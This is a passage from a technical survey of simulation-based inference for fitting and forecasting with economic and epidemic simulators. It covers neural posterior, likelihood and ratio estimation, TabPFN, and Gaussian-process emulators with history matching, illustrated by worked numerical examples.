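min over θ, max over D of { mean of log D(real) + mean of log[1 − D(simulated)] }.

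D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that observation x is real. If real and simulated data are indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than D = ½ everywhere, and the expression equals 2 log ½, or about −1.39. The value rises towards zero as the two become easier to separate.

With logistic regression on x as the discriminator, this method is equivalent in large samples to SMM with the best weights and the average of x as the moment. With a perfect discriminator, it is equivalent to maximum likelihood. A neural network falls between the two and can approach the precision of maximum likelihood as the sample grows. In the experiment with eleven powers, the standard error with a logistic discriminator was about three times that of maximum likelihood, compared with eight times for SMM.

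Kaji and colleagues' main application is a model of why elderly Americans save. De Nardi, French and Jones had earlier fitted the model using the simulated method of moments (SMM), matching 150 moments, each the median wealth of a group defined by age, income and year. They found that only the very rich cared about leaving bequests. Kaji and colleagues used the same model and survey, with 3,259 single retired people, but gave a neural network each person's wealth history, survival, income, age, sex and health. Including sex and health in SMM would have required too many groups. In their fitted model, removing the wish to leave bequests reduces savings by 14% to 19% across income groups, compared with at most 2% under the older estimates.

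The new estimates are strikingly different, but not clearly better. Kaji and colleagues fixed the minimum consumption guaranteed by the government at $4,500 a year, whereas the earlier team estimated it at $2,665, so the two fits differ in more than the method. The new fit also overpredicts people's wealth shortly before death, by 29% in the top income group, and the older estimates are closer in four of the five groups. Kaji and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a few very wealthy people.

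The more serious limitation for forecasting from history is that their theory assumes independent observations and doesn't cover time series. With data on thousands of retired people, a discriminator can learn general differences between real and simulated lives. With only one history of world output, it could memorise the real series. Dividing the history into shorter periods would provide more examples, but they would be dependent and would hide slow changes in growth. Training a neural discriminator is also slower. In one simple test, it took about 30 seconds on a laptop, while a logistic discriminator took less than one second.

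### Sets of estimates

Most of these methods aim for a single estimate, even when the data allow several. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) extends indirect inference to models whose parameters the data determine only partly. It also covers incomplete models, which allow more than one distribution of outcomes for the same parameters. An example is a model of competing firms with several possible equilibria and no rule for choosing between them. In a complete model, the binding function equals the auxiliary model's true value at every parameter value that the data cannot rule out. In the moving-average example without the restriction, the set of such values would contain both 0.5 and 2. The two values imply identical forecasts of x, so a forecaster could use either. The two solutions of the business cycle model would give the same forecasts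 of output but different forecasts of the effect of a rise in saving.

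## Neural estimation of the posterior

ABC discards most of its runs, and a search by simulated moments has to start again for every new data set. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) instead uses every run to train a neural network that takes a data set and returns a posterior. The basic version has five steps:

1. Draw parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with them and store the pair (θ, x), where x is the simulated data or its summary statistics.
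3. Repeat, typically between 1,000 and 100,000 times.
4. Train a network to output a probability density q(θ | x) that is high at the θ that produced each x.
5. Insert the real data x_obs and draw parameter values from q(θ | x_obs).

The method needs no distance and no tolerance, and the real data play no part until the last step.

### Why training leads to the posterior

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of

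−log q(θ | x)

over the stored pairs. Suppose that 60% of the simulated balls that land at 13 metres came from low throws and 40% from high ones. If the network gives a low throw the probability q, its average loss on these runs is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is 0.98 for q = 0.9 and 0.69 for q = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6, the true share. Overconfidence costs more than vagueness, because −log q grows without limit as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero.

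The same holds for continuous parameters. Thiele shows that with unlimited runs the loss equals

average over x of ∫ p(θ | x) log[p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)] dθ + constant.

The integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's estimate of it. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The constant doesn't depend on the network, so a sufficiently flexible network reaches the minimum only by returning the true posterior for every data set.

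In practice the number of runs is limited, and the network can lower its loss by memorising which θ went with which x. This makes its posteriors too narrow. Practitioners usually hold back about a tenth of the runs and stop training when the loss on them stops falling, but overconfident posteriors are still common. The loss is also an average over simulated data sets, so it gives most weight to the kinds that the prior and simulator produce often. If the real record resembles only a handful of the simulated ones, its posterior can be poor even when the average loss is low.

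Thiele points out that the stored runs don't have to be independent. This helps when only part of the simulator is slow. A modeller could simulate an economy once, apply the observation model ten times with different measurement errors, and use all ten records for training.

### Flows and diffusion models

The simplest network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve. For the thrown ball, the best such curve would be centred between the low and high throws and wide enough to cover both, so it would put a lot of probability on angles that are impossible. Most users therefore choose a normalising flow, which starts with draws z from a standard normal distribution and passes them through a series of invertible transformations. A single step might be

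θ = m(x) + s(x) × z,

where the network calculates the shift m and the stretch s from the data. Later steps bend the distribution, which allows skewed posteriors and curved relationships between parameters. To find the density at a given θ, the program runs the transformations backwards to the corresponding z and corrects for the stretching:

q(θ | x) = p_z(z) × |det(∂z/∂θ)|.

If a flow's steps squeeze the distribution to half its width, the density doubles. Flows have trouble with completely separate peaks because a smooth invertible transformation can't split one bell curve in two, so it leaves a thin bridge of probability between the peaks.

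Diffusion models work differently. During training, the program adds random noise to the stored parameter values, and the network learns to remove it with the help of the data x. To draw from the posterior, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Flow matching is a close relative. It mixes a noise draw z with a parameter value θ,

θ_t = (1 − t)z + tθ,

and trains the network to predict the direction of travel, θ − z, from θ_t, t and x. Following the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into posterior draws.

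Deistler and colleagues describe these newer models as very flexible but slower at drawing samples and calculating densities. They consider flows easy to use for problems with few parameters. *Conditional diffusions for amortized neural posterior estimation* (2025) reports that diffusion was more stable, more accurate and faster to train than flows on a varied set of test problems. A modeller can test which works better for a particular simulator with little extra effort, since both kinds of network train on the same stored runs.

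An embedding network can first compress a long series to a few numbers. It trains together with the network that estimates the posterior, so it learns summary statistics suited to inferring the parameters. For time series it is often a recurrent network, which processes the observations in order and updates an internal state after each one.

### Learning the likelihood or a ratio

Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) reverses the roles of parameters and data. It minimises the average of −log q(x | θ), so the network learns how probable each data set is under given parameters. Bayes' rule then gives

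p(θ | x_obs) ∝ q(x_obs | θ) × p(θ),

and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws from the result. The chain calls only the network, so it needs no further simulator runs. A poorly tuned chain can still ruin the answer, and Deistler and colleagues show an example in which the network had learned the likelihood well but the samples were wrong.

NLE is useful when there are many independent data sets with the same parameters, because their likelihoods multiply. A forecaster who treated 38 countries as independent examples of one growth process could train on single simulated countries and multiply the likelihoods afterwards. With NPE, each training example would have to contain 38 simulated countries. Multiplying 38 separate NPE posteriors instead would be risky, partly because networks blur the sharp edges of a uniform prior. If each posterior were 10% too low near an edge, the product would be too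 low by a factor of 55. However, countries share wars, technologies and financial crises, so their independence is doubtful.

Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) has the disadvantage that its network must model every feature of the data, including those that carry no information about the parameters. In the usual setup, NLE also can't learn summaries of the data during training.

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) replaces the density with a classifier. Half of its training examples are genuine pairs of parameters and data. The other half are shuffled, so that each data set comes with parameters from some other run. The classifier estimates the probability d(θ, x) that a pair is genuine. Genuine pairs have density p(x | θ)p(θ) and shuffled ones p(x)p(θ), so the best possible classifier satisfies

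d / (1 − d) = p(x | θ) / p(x) = p(θ | x) / p(θ).

If d = 0.8 for the real data and some θ, that θ is four times as probable after seeing the data as before. Multiplying the ratio by the prior gives the posterior, which is again sampled with a Markov chain. Classifiers are easier to train than densities, and NRE can learn to compress both the data and the parameters. NRE becomes less precise when the data are very informative, because a classifier can hardly distinguish between large ratios. Ratios of 500 and 1,000, for example, correspond to d = 0.998 and d = 0.999. Dyer and colleagues used a refinement in which the network is trained to pick the right parameters from several candidates.

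With NLE or NRE, a forecaster who disagrees with the prior can replace it directly. An NPE posterior already includes the prior, but the forecaster can still change it by reweighting the posterior draws by p_new(θ) / p_old(θ), provided the old prior covered the region where the new posterior is concentrated.

### Amortised and sequential training

A network trained on draws from the whole prior is "amortised", meaning that the computation happens once and the network then returns a posterior for any data set of the same kind almost immediately. This helps even a forecaster with only one history. When a statistical office revises its figures, the forecaster can run the revised series through the same network. The forecaster can also run hundreds of simulated histories through it to check whether it recovers their known parameters.

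However, most runs may be irrelevant to the real data. If the data narrow each of five parameters to a tenth of its prior range, only about one prior draw in 100,000 falls in the right region. Sequential methods aim to concentrate later runs in that region. They train a first network on a modest number of runs, use its estimate of the posterior for the real data to propose the next parameter values, and retrain over several rounds.

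These proposals no longer come from the prior, and ignoring the change gives wrong answers. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to slow and explosive growth, and the data favour slow growth by four to one. The second round then draws slow-growth parameters four times as often. A network trained on that round alone would combine this 4:1 proposal with the 4:1 evidence and report odds of 16:1. This is the same double counting that spoiled the early sequential ABC algorithm. The remedy in the version that Dyer and colleagues used is to minimise the average of

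−log[ q(θ | x) × p̃(θ) / p(θ) / Z(x) ],

where p̃ is the proposal distribution and Z(x) makes the whole expression integrate to one. The product in brackets has to match the distorted distribution of the training runs, so q on its own settles at the undistorted posterior. In the example, the product learns 16:1, the factor p̃/p accounts for 4:1, and q keeps the correct 4:1.

NLE needs no correction, because the probability of data given θ doesn't depend on how often the modeller chose θ. For NPE, truncation is a simpler alternative to correction. It draws from the original prior but skips parameter values outside the region that holds, say, 99.9% of the current posterior's probability. Inside that region the proposal is the prior times a constant, which leaves the posterior unchanged.

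Thiele recommends sequential training when the posterior is much narrower than the prior, but names two disadvantages. If an early round wrongly rules out a region, later rounds will not simulate there and may never reveal the mistake. In the thrown-ball example, if the first network covered only the low throws, later rounds might never recover the high ones. A sequential network is also reliable only near one data set, so testing it on hundreds of simulated histories would require repeating the whole procedure for each.

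### Ready-made estimators

Since 2025, modellers have been able to skip the training. TabPFN is a neural network for tables. Its developers trained it on a huge number of artificial data sets, and given a table of examples and a new row with one value missing, it returns a probability distribution for that value. Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, gave it tables in which each row was a simulator run and the missing value was a parameter of the real system. TabPFN predicts only one number at a time, so they built up the posterior in stages:

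p(θ₁, θ₂ | x) = p(θ₁ | x) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, x).

The program draws θ₁, adds it to the row as if it were data, and then draws θ₂.

They tested this on a standard set of ten problems with known posteriors, which Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues published in 2021 as *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*. The problems include an epidemic, a predator–prey model and a two-parameter problem whose posterior consists of two crescents. The original comparison used 1,000 to 100,000 simulator runs per problem. Neural methods generally did better than ABC, but no method was best on every problem. The usual score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish draws from the estimated posterior and draws from the true one. It ranges from 0.5, which is perfect, to 1, which is a complete failure.

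With only 100 runs, TabPFN was much better than NPE and NLE on most tasks. With 1,000 or 10,000 runs it was generally competitive, although NLE did better on a task with a simple likelihood and a complicated posterior. TabPFN works well with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For larger sets of runs, Vetter and colleagues gave it only the runs closest to the real data, much as in ABC, and with 100,000 runs this matched or beat the trained networks. In a sequential version, 100 runs of the epidemic model were enough for a nearly perfect score. However, drawing samples from the posterior took longer than with NPE, and NPE with its own embedding network did better when the data had too many columns for TabPFN.

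Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, tried a hybrid that uses TabPFN only to produce summary statistics and then trains a flow on them. On 17 tasks with 10,000 runs each, using TabPFN directly scored best on 11 and the hybrid on four. The hybrid's summaries often captured each parameter well separately but captured the relationships between parameters poorly. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because forecasts often depend on combinations of parameters.

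Their results on time series are more worrying. Three of the tasks had series of 50 to 100 observations, about the length of an annual economic record, and every method did badly on them. The median of the best scores was 0.857. With a single parameter, a posterior of the right width would get that score if it were centred about two standard deviations from the correct place. One of the three simulators was a first-order autoregression, which is among the simplest time-series models. The ordinary NPE in this comparison did not use a recurrent network or any other design for series, so a better embedding network might have helped. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that 10,000 runs are enough just because the simulator is simple.

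### Tests on economic simulators

Neural networks first improved on older Bayesian fits of economic agent-based models by approximating the likelihood. Platt assumed that each observation depends only on the previous three and trained a network to predict its distribution as a mixture of bell curves. Platt compared this method with kernel density estimation, the method mentioned earlier that treats observations as independent draws around a stable level. The tests used data generated with known parameters from two stock market models and a random walk, and measured how far the posterior means were from the true values. The neural method had the smaller overall error in every case and was closer on 81% of the individual parameters.

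The random walk is the most relevant case for growth forecasters. After 700 of 1,000 steps, its drift rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and its volatility doubled. Platt's method estimated the two drifts at 0.51 and 0.69. Kernel density estimation gave 0.53 and 0.50, which wrongly implies a slight slowdown. However, Platt's method needs 100 simulator runs and a newly trained network for every parameter value it tries. A Markov chain of 5,000 steps would take 500,000 runs and 5,000 networks.

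Dyer and colleagues avoided this by training one network for all parameter values. They tested NPE and NRE against kernel density estimation on two models with known likelihoods, which let them calculate the correct posteriors. The first was William Brock and Cars Hommes's model of a stock market, in which traders switch between four forecasting rules. Dyer and colleagues estimated four parameters from 100 observations, using 10,000 runs for the neural methods (in ten sequential rounds) and 150,000 for kernel density estimation. The second model describes three related asset prices that follow random walks with drift, and here they used 1,000 runs for the neural methods and a million for kernel density estimation. The errors below are Wasserstein distances, which measure how far draws from the estimated posterior would have to move to match draws from the correct one.

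| Model | Kernel density | NPE, learned summaries | NPE, hand-picked summaries | NRE, learned summaries | NRE, hand-picked summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, traders switch readily | 0.690 | 0.477 | 0.336 | 0.241 | 0.299 |
| Stock market, traders switch reluctantly | 0.304 | 0.154 | 0.306 | 0.164 | 0.291 |
| Three asset prices | 0.364 | 0.099 | not tested | 0.107 | not tested |

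The saving in runs is impressive, but kernel density estimation was a weak baseline. Its central assumption is false here because the asset prices have no stable level, so even unlimited runs would not have given the correct posterior. ABC with well-chosen summaries would have been a stronger baseline. The choice of summaries mattered as much as the choice between neural methods. With hand-picked summaries such as the mean, variance and autocorrelations, the advantage almost disappeared in the second stock market test. In the first test, the same summaries gave NPE a smaller error than learned ones.

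Modellers often revise their simulators. In *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) tested whether a network trained on the old version can be reused. They trained a network on 10,000 runs of the Brock–Hommes model, halved the parameter that controls how readily traders switch strategies, and continued training with 2,500 runs of the changed model. The median error over 20 attempts was 0.136, compared with 0.706 for a new network trained on the same number of runs. The result for the new network comes from a single attempt, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

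Reusing the old network gave no such benefit for the asset-price model, where only the observed data changed. The errors were 0.222 with the old network and 0.225 without it. Updating only a small part of the network, a popular way to save memory with large language models, gave larger errors in one common version and no consistent improvement in two others. Reusing a network is therefore worth trying after a modest revision to the simulator, if one already exists from before the revision. Training one just to adapt it would have raised the total to 12,500 runs.

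### A macroeconomic model of 38 countries

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious of these economic applications and uses real data. It simulates the households, firms, banks and government of each of the 38 OECD countries, with one simulated agent for every 1,000 real ones. Tax rates, balance sheets and the links between industries came directly from data. Wiese and colleagues then selected seven of the many remaining behavioural parameters, choosing those that seemed to improve forecasts the most.

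Three of the seven parameters were on/off switches for mechanisms that let firms use their own growth forecasts and adjust prices to their own demand and costs. Wiese and colleagues tried all eight combinations and kept the one with the smallest error in tracking past GDP growth, which in every country had all three mechanisms switched off. NPE and NRE then estimated the other four parameters, which describe firms' target inventories and how far shortages of labour, materials and capital restrain their production plans. The data for this step were only five numbers per country: the average growth rates of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013.

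For Austria, the estimated influence of labour shortages was 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and that of capital shortages was 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. The uniform prior from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the data roughly halved the uncertainty about these two parameters. The data determined the other two parameters much more precisely.

Wiese and colleagues then made forecasts from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. They compared the errors with those of a first-order autoregression and of an earlier agent-based model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which has no free parameters. The table shows how much smaller the typical error was than the autoregression's after three years. Negative numbers mean a larger error.

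| Quantity | IIASA model | New model, NPE | New model, NRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −10% | 62% | 50% |
| Inflation | 2% | 63% | 66% |
| Household consumption | −22% | 44% | 40% |
| Government consumption | 0% | 45% | 37% |
| Investment | 31% | 58% | 56% |

These are large improvements, and the new model also beat the IIASA model overall in 33 of the 38 countries. But these results don't show how much the fitting contributed. The new model differs from the older one in many other ways, including a housing market and different production rules, and Wiese and colleagues did not report forecasts from the new model with unfitted parameters.

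The scoring also favours models with too little randomness, because it measures the error of individual simulated paths instead of the error of their average. If a model's paths scatter as widely as real outcomes do, their typical error is √2 times that of a model with the same central forecast and no scatter. Understating the uncertainty could therefore reduce the error by up to 29% compared with a benchmark that has the right spread. This could explain part of a 62% improvement, but not all of it. The starting dates also fall in a calm period, and taking medians limits the influence of the few forecasts that ran into the 2020 pandemic.

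### Choosing a method

The Python package sbi implements NPE, NLE, NRE and their sequential versions, and Thiele's 2026 examples use it. BayesFlow, another Python package, focuses on amortised inference. Deistler and colleagues also mention sbijax and swyft. Vetter and colleagues have published their code for using TabPFN.

Computing time usually limits the choice of method more than software does. Sixteen processors provide about 1.4 million seconds of computation a day. Dividing this by the number of runs a method needs gives the longest each run can take for the fit to finish within a day. The table shows these maximum run times, using run counts typical of the examples so far. The limits on the number of parameters are rules of thumb, and all assume that the data can determine the parameters.

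A modeller with a single history and a simulator that takes a few seconds per run can reasonably start by storing 10,000 to 100,000 runs, with parameters drawn from the prior. ABC, NPE, NRE and TabPFN can all use the same runs, so the modeller can compare their posteriors and forecasts without new simulations. If the results disagree, sequential training can add runs where the estimated posterior is concentrated. Simulated moments are enough when the forecast needs only a best estimate. If each run takes hours, the modeller needs an emulator.

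| Method | Runs for one fit | Longest run for a one-day fit | Parameters | For another data set | Full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter with Markov chain | 20 million | 0.07 seconds | Up to dozens | New runs | Yes |
| Synthetic likelihood | 4 million | 0.3 seconds | Up to about 10 | New runs | Yes |
| ABC | 100,000 | 14 seconds | Up to about 5 | Same runs | Yes, but too wide |
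| Simulated moments, indirect inference | 5,000 | 5 minutes | Up to about 10 | New search | No, one estimate with standard errors |
| Amortised NPE | 10,000 to 100,000 | 14 seconds to 2 minutes | Up to about 10, more with diffusion models | Same network, immediate | Yes |
| Sequential NPE | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2 to 23 minutes | Up to about 10 | New runs | Yes |
| NLE or NRE | 10,000 to 100,000 | 14 seconds to 2 minutes | Up to dozens | Same network, new Markov chain | Yes |
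| TabPFN | 100 to 10,000 | 2 minutes to 4 hours | Up to about 10 | Same runs, no training | Yes |
| Emulator | Tens to hundreds | Hours | Up to about 20 | Same emulator | Yes, including the emulator's error |

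## Emulators and history matching for slow simulators

If each run of a simulator takes an hour, the 100,000 runs of a typical ABC analysis take more than eleven years on one processor and over eight months on 16. On the same 16 processors, 10,000 runs to train a neural network would take 26 days, but 200 runs would take only half a day. An emulator fitted to a few hundred such runs predicts the simulator's output at untried parameter values and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical time for one prediction at about a ten-millionth of a second. A modeller can therefore search the parameter space with the emulator and run the simulator only at the parameter values that matter.

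### Gaussian-process emulators

The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the output as an unknown smooth function of the parameters. It assumes that two runs have similar outputs if their parameter values are close together, with a correlation such as

c = exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the two settings and ℓ is a length that controls how quickly the similarity fades. Let m be a first guess at the output and σ the typical size of departures from it. If y lists the outputs of the completed runs, K holds the correlations between those runs, and k holds their correlations with a new setting θ, the prediction at θ has

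mean = m + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = σ² (1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k).

Suppose a slow growth simulator has no randomness and one uncertain parameter, the productivity of research, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Runs at 0, 0.5 and 1 give average growth of 1%, 2% and 4% a year. Take m = 2%, σ = 1.5 percentage points and ℓ = 0.5. At θ = 0.3, the formula gives the three runs weights of 0.43, 0.75 and −0.14, which multiply their differences from m:

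2 + 0.43 × (−1) + 0.75 × 0 − 0.14 × 2 = 1.29.

The emulator therefore predicts growth of 1.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 0.30 at θ = 0.1, which is closer to a completed run, and to zero at the completed runs.

In practice, modellers usually replace the constant m with a low-order polynomial in the parameters and estimate σ and ℓ from the runs. Vernon, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian emulation and history matching of JUNE*, advise including the polynomial because a Gaussian process alone can typically capture either the broad trend or the local detail, but rarely both. They also let each emulator depend only on the parameters that noticeably affect its output, and treat the effect of the others as a small amount of extra noise.

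The modeller chooses the parameter settings for the first runs, called design points. A grid is impractical with many parameters, since even the corners of a 19-parameter space would take 524,288 runs. A Latin hypercube design divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice. Modellers generate many such designs and pick one that keeps the points far apart. A rough rule is ten design points per parameter, plus a tenth as many for validation.

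### Checking the emulator on held-out runs

To validate an emulator, the modeller uses it to predict runs it was not trained on and divides each error by the predicted standard deviation. About 95% of the results should lie between −2 and 2. Even if they do, errors that mostly have the same sign, or large errors concentrated in one region, suggest a problem. In the growth example, new runs at 0.3 and 0.7 give 1.48% and 2.68%. The emulator predicted 1.29% and 2.99%, so it missed by 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. Both errors are acceptable, but two runs are too few for a real test.

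Iskauskas and colleagues held back more than half of the 800 runs in each round to test the emulators. They also checked that the emulators never rejected a setting that the simulator's own output would have kept. This check matters because an overconfident emulator can permanently discard good settings, while one that is too uncertain only slows the search. A few emulators needed a larger variance or one or two more training runs.

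### Random simulators, many outputs and long series

If the simulator is random, the modeller runs it several times at each design point and emulates the average output. The emulator needs a noise term because an average of a limited number of runs is uncertain. The variation between runs also matters when comparing the simulator with history, since the real record is like a single run, not an average.

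This variation can differ greatly across the parameter space. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) fitted a random simulator of HIV in Uganda, using one deliberately high value for the variation everywhere. The follow-up, *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2016), trained a second set of emulators to predict the variance at each setting, which reduced the total from 351,700 runs to 201,700. Both totals are far above a few hundred because the researchers ran the simulator 100 times at each of 2,000 to 3,500 design points. For a slow, noisy simulator, repetitions are therefore the first thing to plan for.

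For several outputs, the simplest approach is to build a separate emulator for each. Vernon and colleagues consider it inefficient to emulate one overall score of the mismatch with the data instead. The score depends on every parameter that affects any output and tends to have many local peaks and troughs, whereas individual outputs are usually simpler.

Neighbouring points of a long series carry much the same information, so emulating a few dates is often enough. Vernon and colleagues smoothed daily deaths and emulated them at selected dates. *History matching for functional data* (2025) extends the approach to whole curves and applies it to tsunami warnings. For a growth simulator, it makes sense to emulate output at perhaps five or ten dates, and to use its logarithm because a few explosive runs would otherwise dominate the fit.

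### Ruling out parameter values in waves

History matching uses emulators to discard parameter values that are very unlikely to reproduce the data. For an observation z, the implausibility of a setting is

I(θ) = |z − emulator mean| / √(V_emulator + V_observation + V_model).

The three variances describe the emulator's uncertainty, the measurement error, and the simulator's error, meaning how far it would be from reality even with the best parameters. A random simulator adds a fourth variance for the variation between runs. Modellers usually discard settings with an implausibility above 3. They justify this with Friedrich Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean.

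Suppose growth in the real economy was 2.5% a year, and the measurement error and the model error each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The emulator trained on three runs gives:

| θ | Predicted growth | Emulator's standard deviation | Implausibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00% | 0.30 | 4.6 | Discard |
| 0.3 | 1.29% | 0.44 | 2.6 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 2.00% | 0 | 3.5 | Discard |
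| 0.7 | 2.99% | 0.44 | 1.1 | Keep |
| 0.9 | 3.82% | 0.30 | 4.0 | Discard |

The prediction at 0.3 is further from the data than the one at 0.5, but this first wave keeps 0.3 and rules out 0.5 because the emulator's prediction is more uncertain at 0.3. A low implausibility can therefore mean either a good fit or a lack of information. The wave keeps the values from 0.20 to 0.40 and from 0.51 to 0.86, or 55% of the original space.

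The second wave runs the simulator only in the two regions that remain. Adding the runs at 0.3 and 0.7 to the emulator eliminates the lower region and shrinks the upper one to between 0.53 and 0.76, which is 23% of the original space. The outputs in this example come from the formula 1 + θ + 2θ², so we can also apply the same rule to the simulator itself, which would keep 0.52 to 0.76. History matching usually stops when the emulator's uncertainty is much smaller than the other two errors, as it is here, because another wave would rule out almost nothing more.

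For simulators with more parameters, each wave also makes emulation easier. The simulator behaves more smoothly over a smaller region, the runs are closer together, and parameter effects that were hidden by stronger ones can be detected. Modellers can leave outputs that are hard to emulate at first until later waves, because a setting that fails badly on one output stays ruled out however well it matches the others. Andrianakis and colleagues left two of their 18 outputs out of the first wave for this reason.

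The simplest rule for several outputs is to discard a setting if its largest implausibility exceeds 3, but the risk of discarding a good setting grows with the number of outputs. With 18 independent outputs, the best setting would fail on at least one of them about 5% of the time if errors are normal, and 60% of the time in the worst case that Pukelsheim's theorem allows. Some modellers therefore use the second or third largest implausibility instead, at least in early waves.

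### An empty result, or a set without probabilities

History matching can rule out every setting, as the first wave would have done if growth in the example had been 5%. The simulator never produces more than 4%, so matching the data would take a model error of at least 0.32 points instead of 0.1. The modeller would then have to decide whether an error of that size is credible, or look for a bug, an understated measurement error or a missing mechanism. ABC with a fixed share of accepted draws would have returned the values nearest to 1 with no warning of the misfit.

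The variances should start at the largest values the modeller considers reasonable. Reducing them later only removes more settings, but increasing them means starting again, because earlier waves have removed settings that the larger values would have kept.

History matching leaves a set of parameter values without assigning them probabilities. In the example, 0.65 fits almost perfectly and 0.75 is close to the limit, but history matching treats both as values it has not ruled out. Running the forecast across the set gives a range like that of GLUE, with a better-justified threshold. Andrianakis and colleagues argue that this is often all a modeller needs, and that many complex simulators are not accurate enough to justify detailed probabilities.

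### From emulator to posterior

A full Bayesian fit can use the same emulators. If all the errors are normal and independent, the approximate log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

log L(θ) = −½ Σ [ (z_i − mean_i)² / V_i + log V_i ],

where V_i is the sum of the variances for output i, including the emulator's. This resembles synthetic likelihood, except that a Markov chain needs no new simulator runs at each step. Where the emulator is uncertain, V_i is larger and the posterior generally wider. History matching is a useful first stage, because it finds the small region where the emulators have to be accurate.

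Climate scientists often use a different first stage. Their models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they represent clouds by simplified rules with uncertain parameters. According to *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Convective Parameters in an Idealized GCM* (2020), ordinary Markov chain methods generally need 100,000 to a million runs, which is out of the question for a climate model. The scheme in *Calibrate, Emulate, Sample* (2020) has three steps:

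1. Calibrate. Run the simulator at a few dozen settings and move each towards a better fit with the data. Repeat this for several rounds, typically with around 100 runs in total.
2. Emulate. Train a Gaussian process on these runs, most of which are now close to the best-fitting region.
3. Sample. Run a Markov chain on the emulator to obtain the posterior.

The calibration step usually relies on ensemble Kalman inversion, which moves each setting by

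C_θs (C_ss + Γ)⁻¹ (s_obs − s).

Here s and s_obs are the simulated and observed summaries, C_θs is the covariance between parameters and summaries across the current runs, C_ss is the covariance of the summaries, and Γ is the covariance of the noise. This update is much like the regression adjustment in ABC, but the simulator then runs again at the adjusted values. It needs no derivatives of the simulator. The parameter settings tend to bunch together after a few rounds, so their spread is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, which the other two steps are meant to provide.

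Climate modellers match long-run statistics rather than the weather on particular days, which makes the data noisy. *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race* (2025) compares how much computation different versions of the calibration step need to reach a given accuracy on such problems. In the 2020 tests on a simplified global climate model, the 99% region of the posterior contained the true parameters used to generate the artificial data. This is encouraging, but a region this wide would usually contain them even if the posterior were somewhat wrong. If the calibration runs all gather around one good fit, the emulator also has little training data near any other, a problem that history matching largely avoids.

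Forecasting still requires the slow simulator. The modeller can run it forward from a few dozen posterior draws, or let every original run continue past the end of the data and emulate the forecast as another output.

### Epidemics, particle collisions and an island economy

Andrianakis and colleagues matched the HIV simulator, whose 22 parameters mostly describe sexual behaviour, to 18 figures on population, infections and relationships. Nine waves of history matching reduced the parameter space to about 10⁻¹¹ of its original volume. In a final batch of runs from this region, 65% matched all 18 figures, whereas the first wave's runs missed the infection data entirely. Even so, an approximate posterior was flat for nine of the 22 parameters.

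JUNE, which simulates COVID-19 among England's 55 million residents, is much slower. Each run takes about ten hours on 64 processor cores. Vernon and colleagues varied 20 parameters, starting with 150 runs. After five waves of history matching, the simulator reproduced deaths in the first part of the pandemic reasonably well, though eight of the parameters remained relatively unconstrained.

Covasim is a faster COVID-19 simulator that takes about 30 seconds per run. An earlier fit to data from the Seattle area used over 100,000 runs to find combinations of parameters and random numbers that matched the record. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for parameters that would match with any random numbers, and needed about 5,300 runs. Four successive waves left 7.2%, 5.6%, 2.1% and 0.8% of the parameter space,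 and ABC on the emulators then produced a posterior. However, O'Gara and colleagues assumed no model error or measurement error and lowered the cut-off from 3 to 2.5 between waves, so the final region is probably too small. When they simulated what more testing and contact tracing would have achieved, their fit also produced a sharp spike in infections, and the earlier fit seemed to follow the data more closely.

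Iskauskas and colleagues applied history matching to two rival models, with 19 and 23 parameters, of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles. They had 432 measurements but emulated only 50 to 70 in each wave, chosen to represent the rest. Runs from the final regions matched at least 390 of the 432. For some pairs of parameters, the surviving values were concentrated in two separate areas, so a search for a single best fit could have missed one of them.

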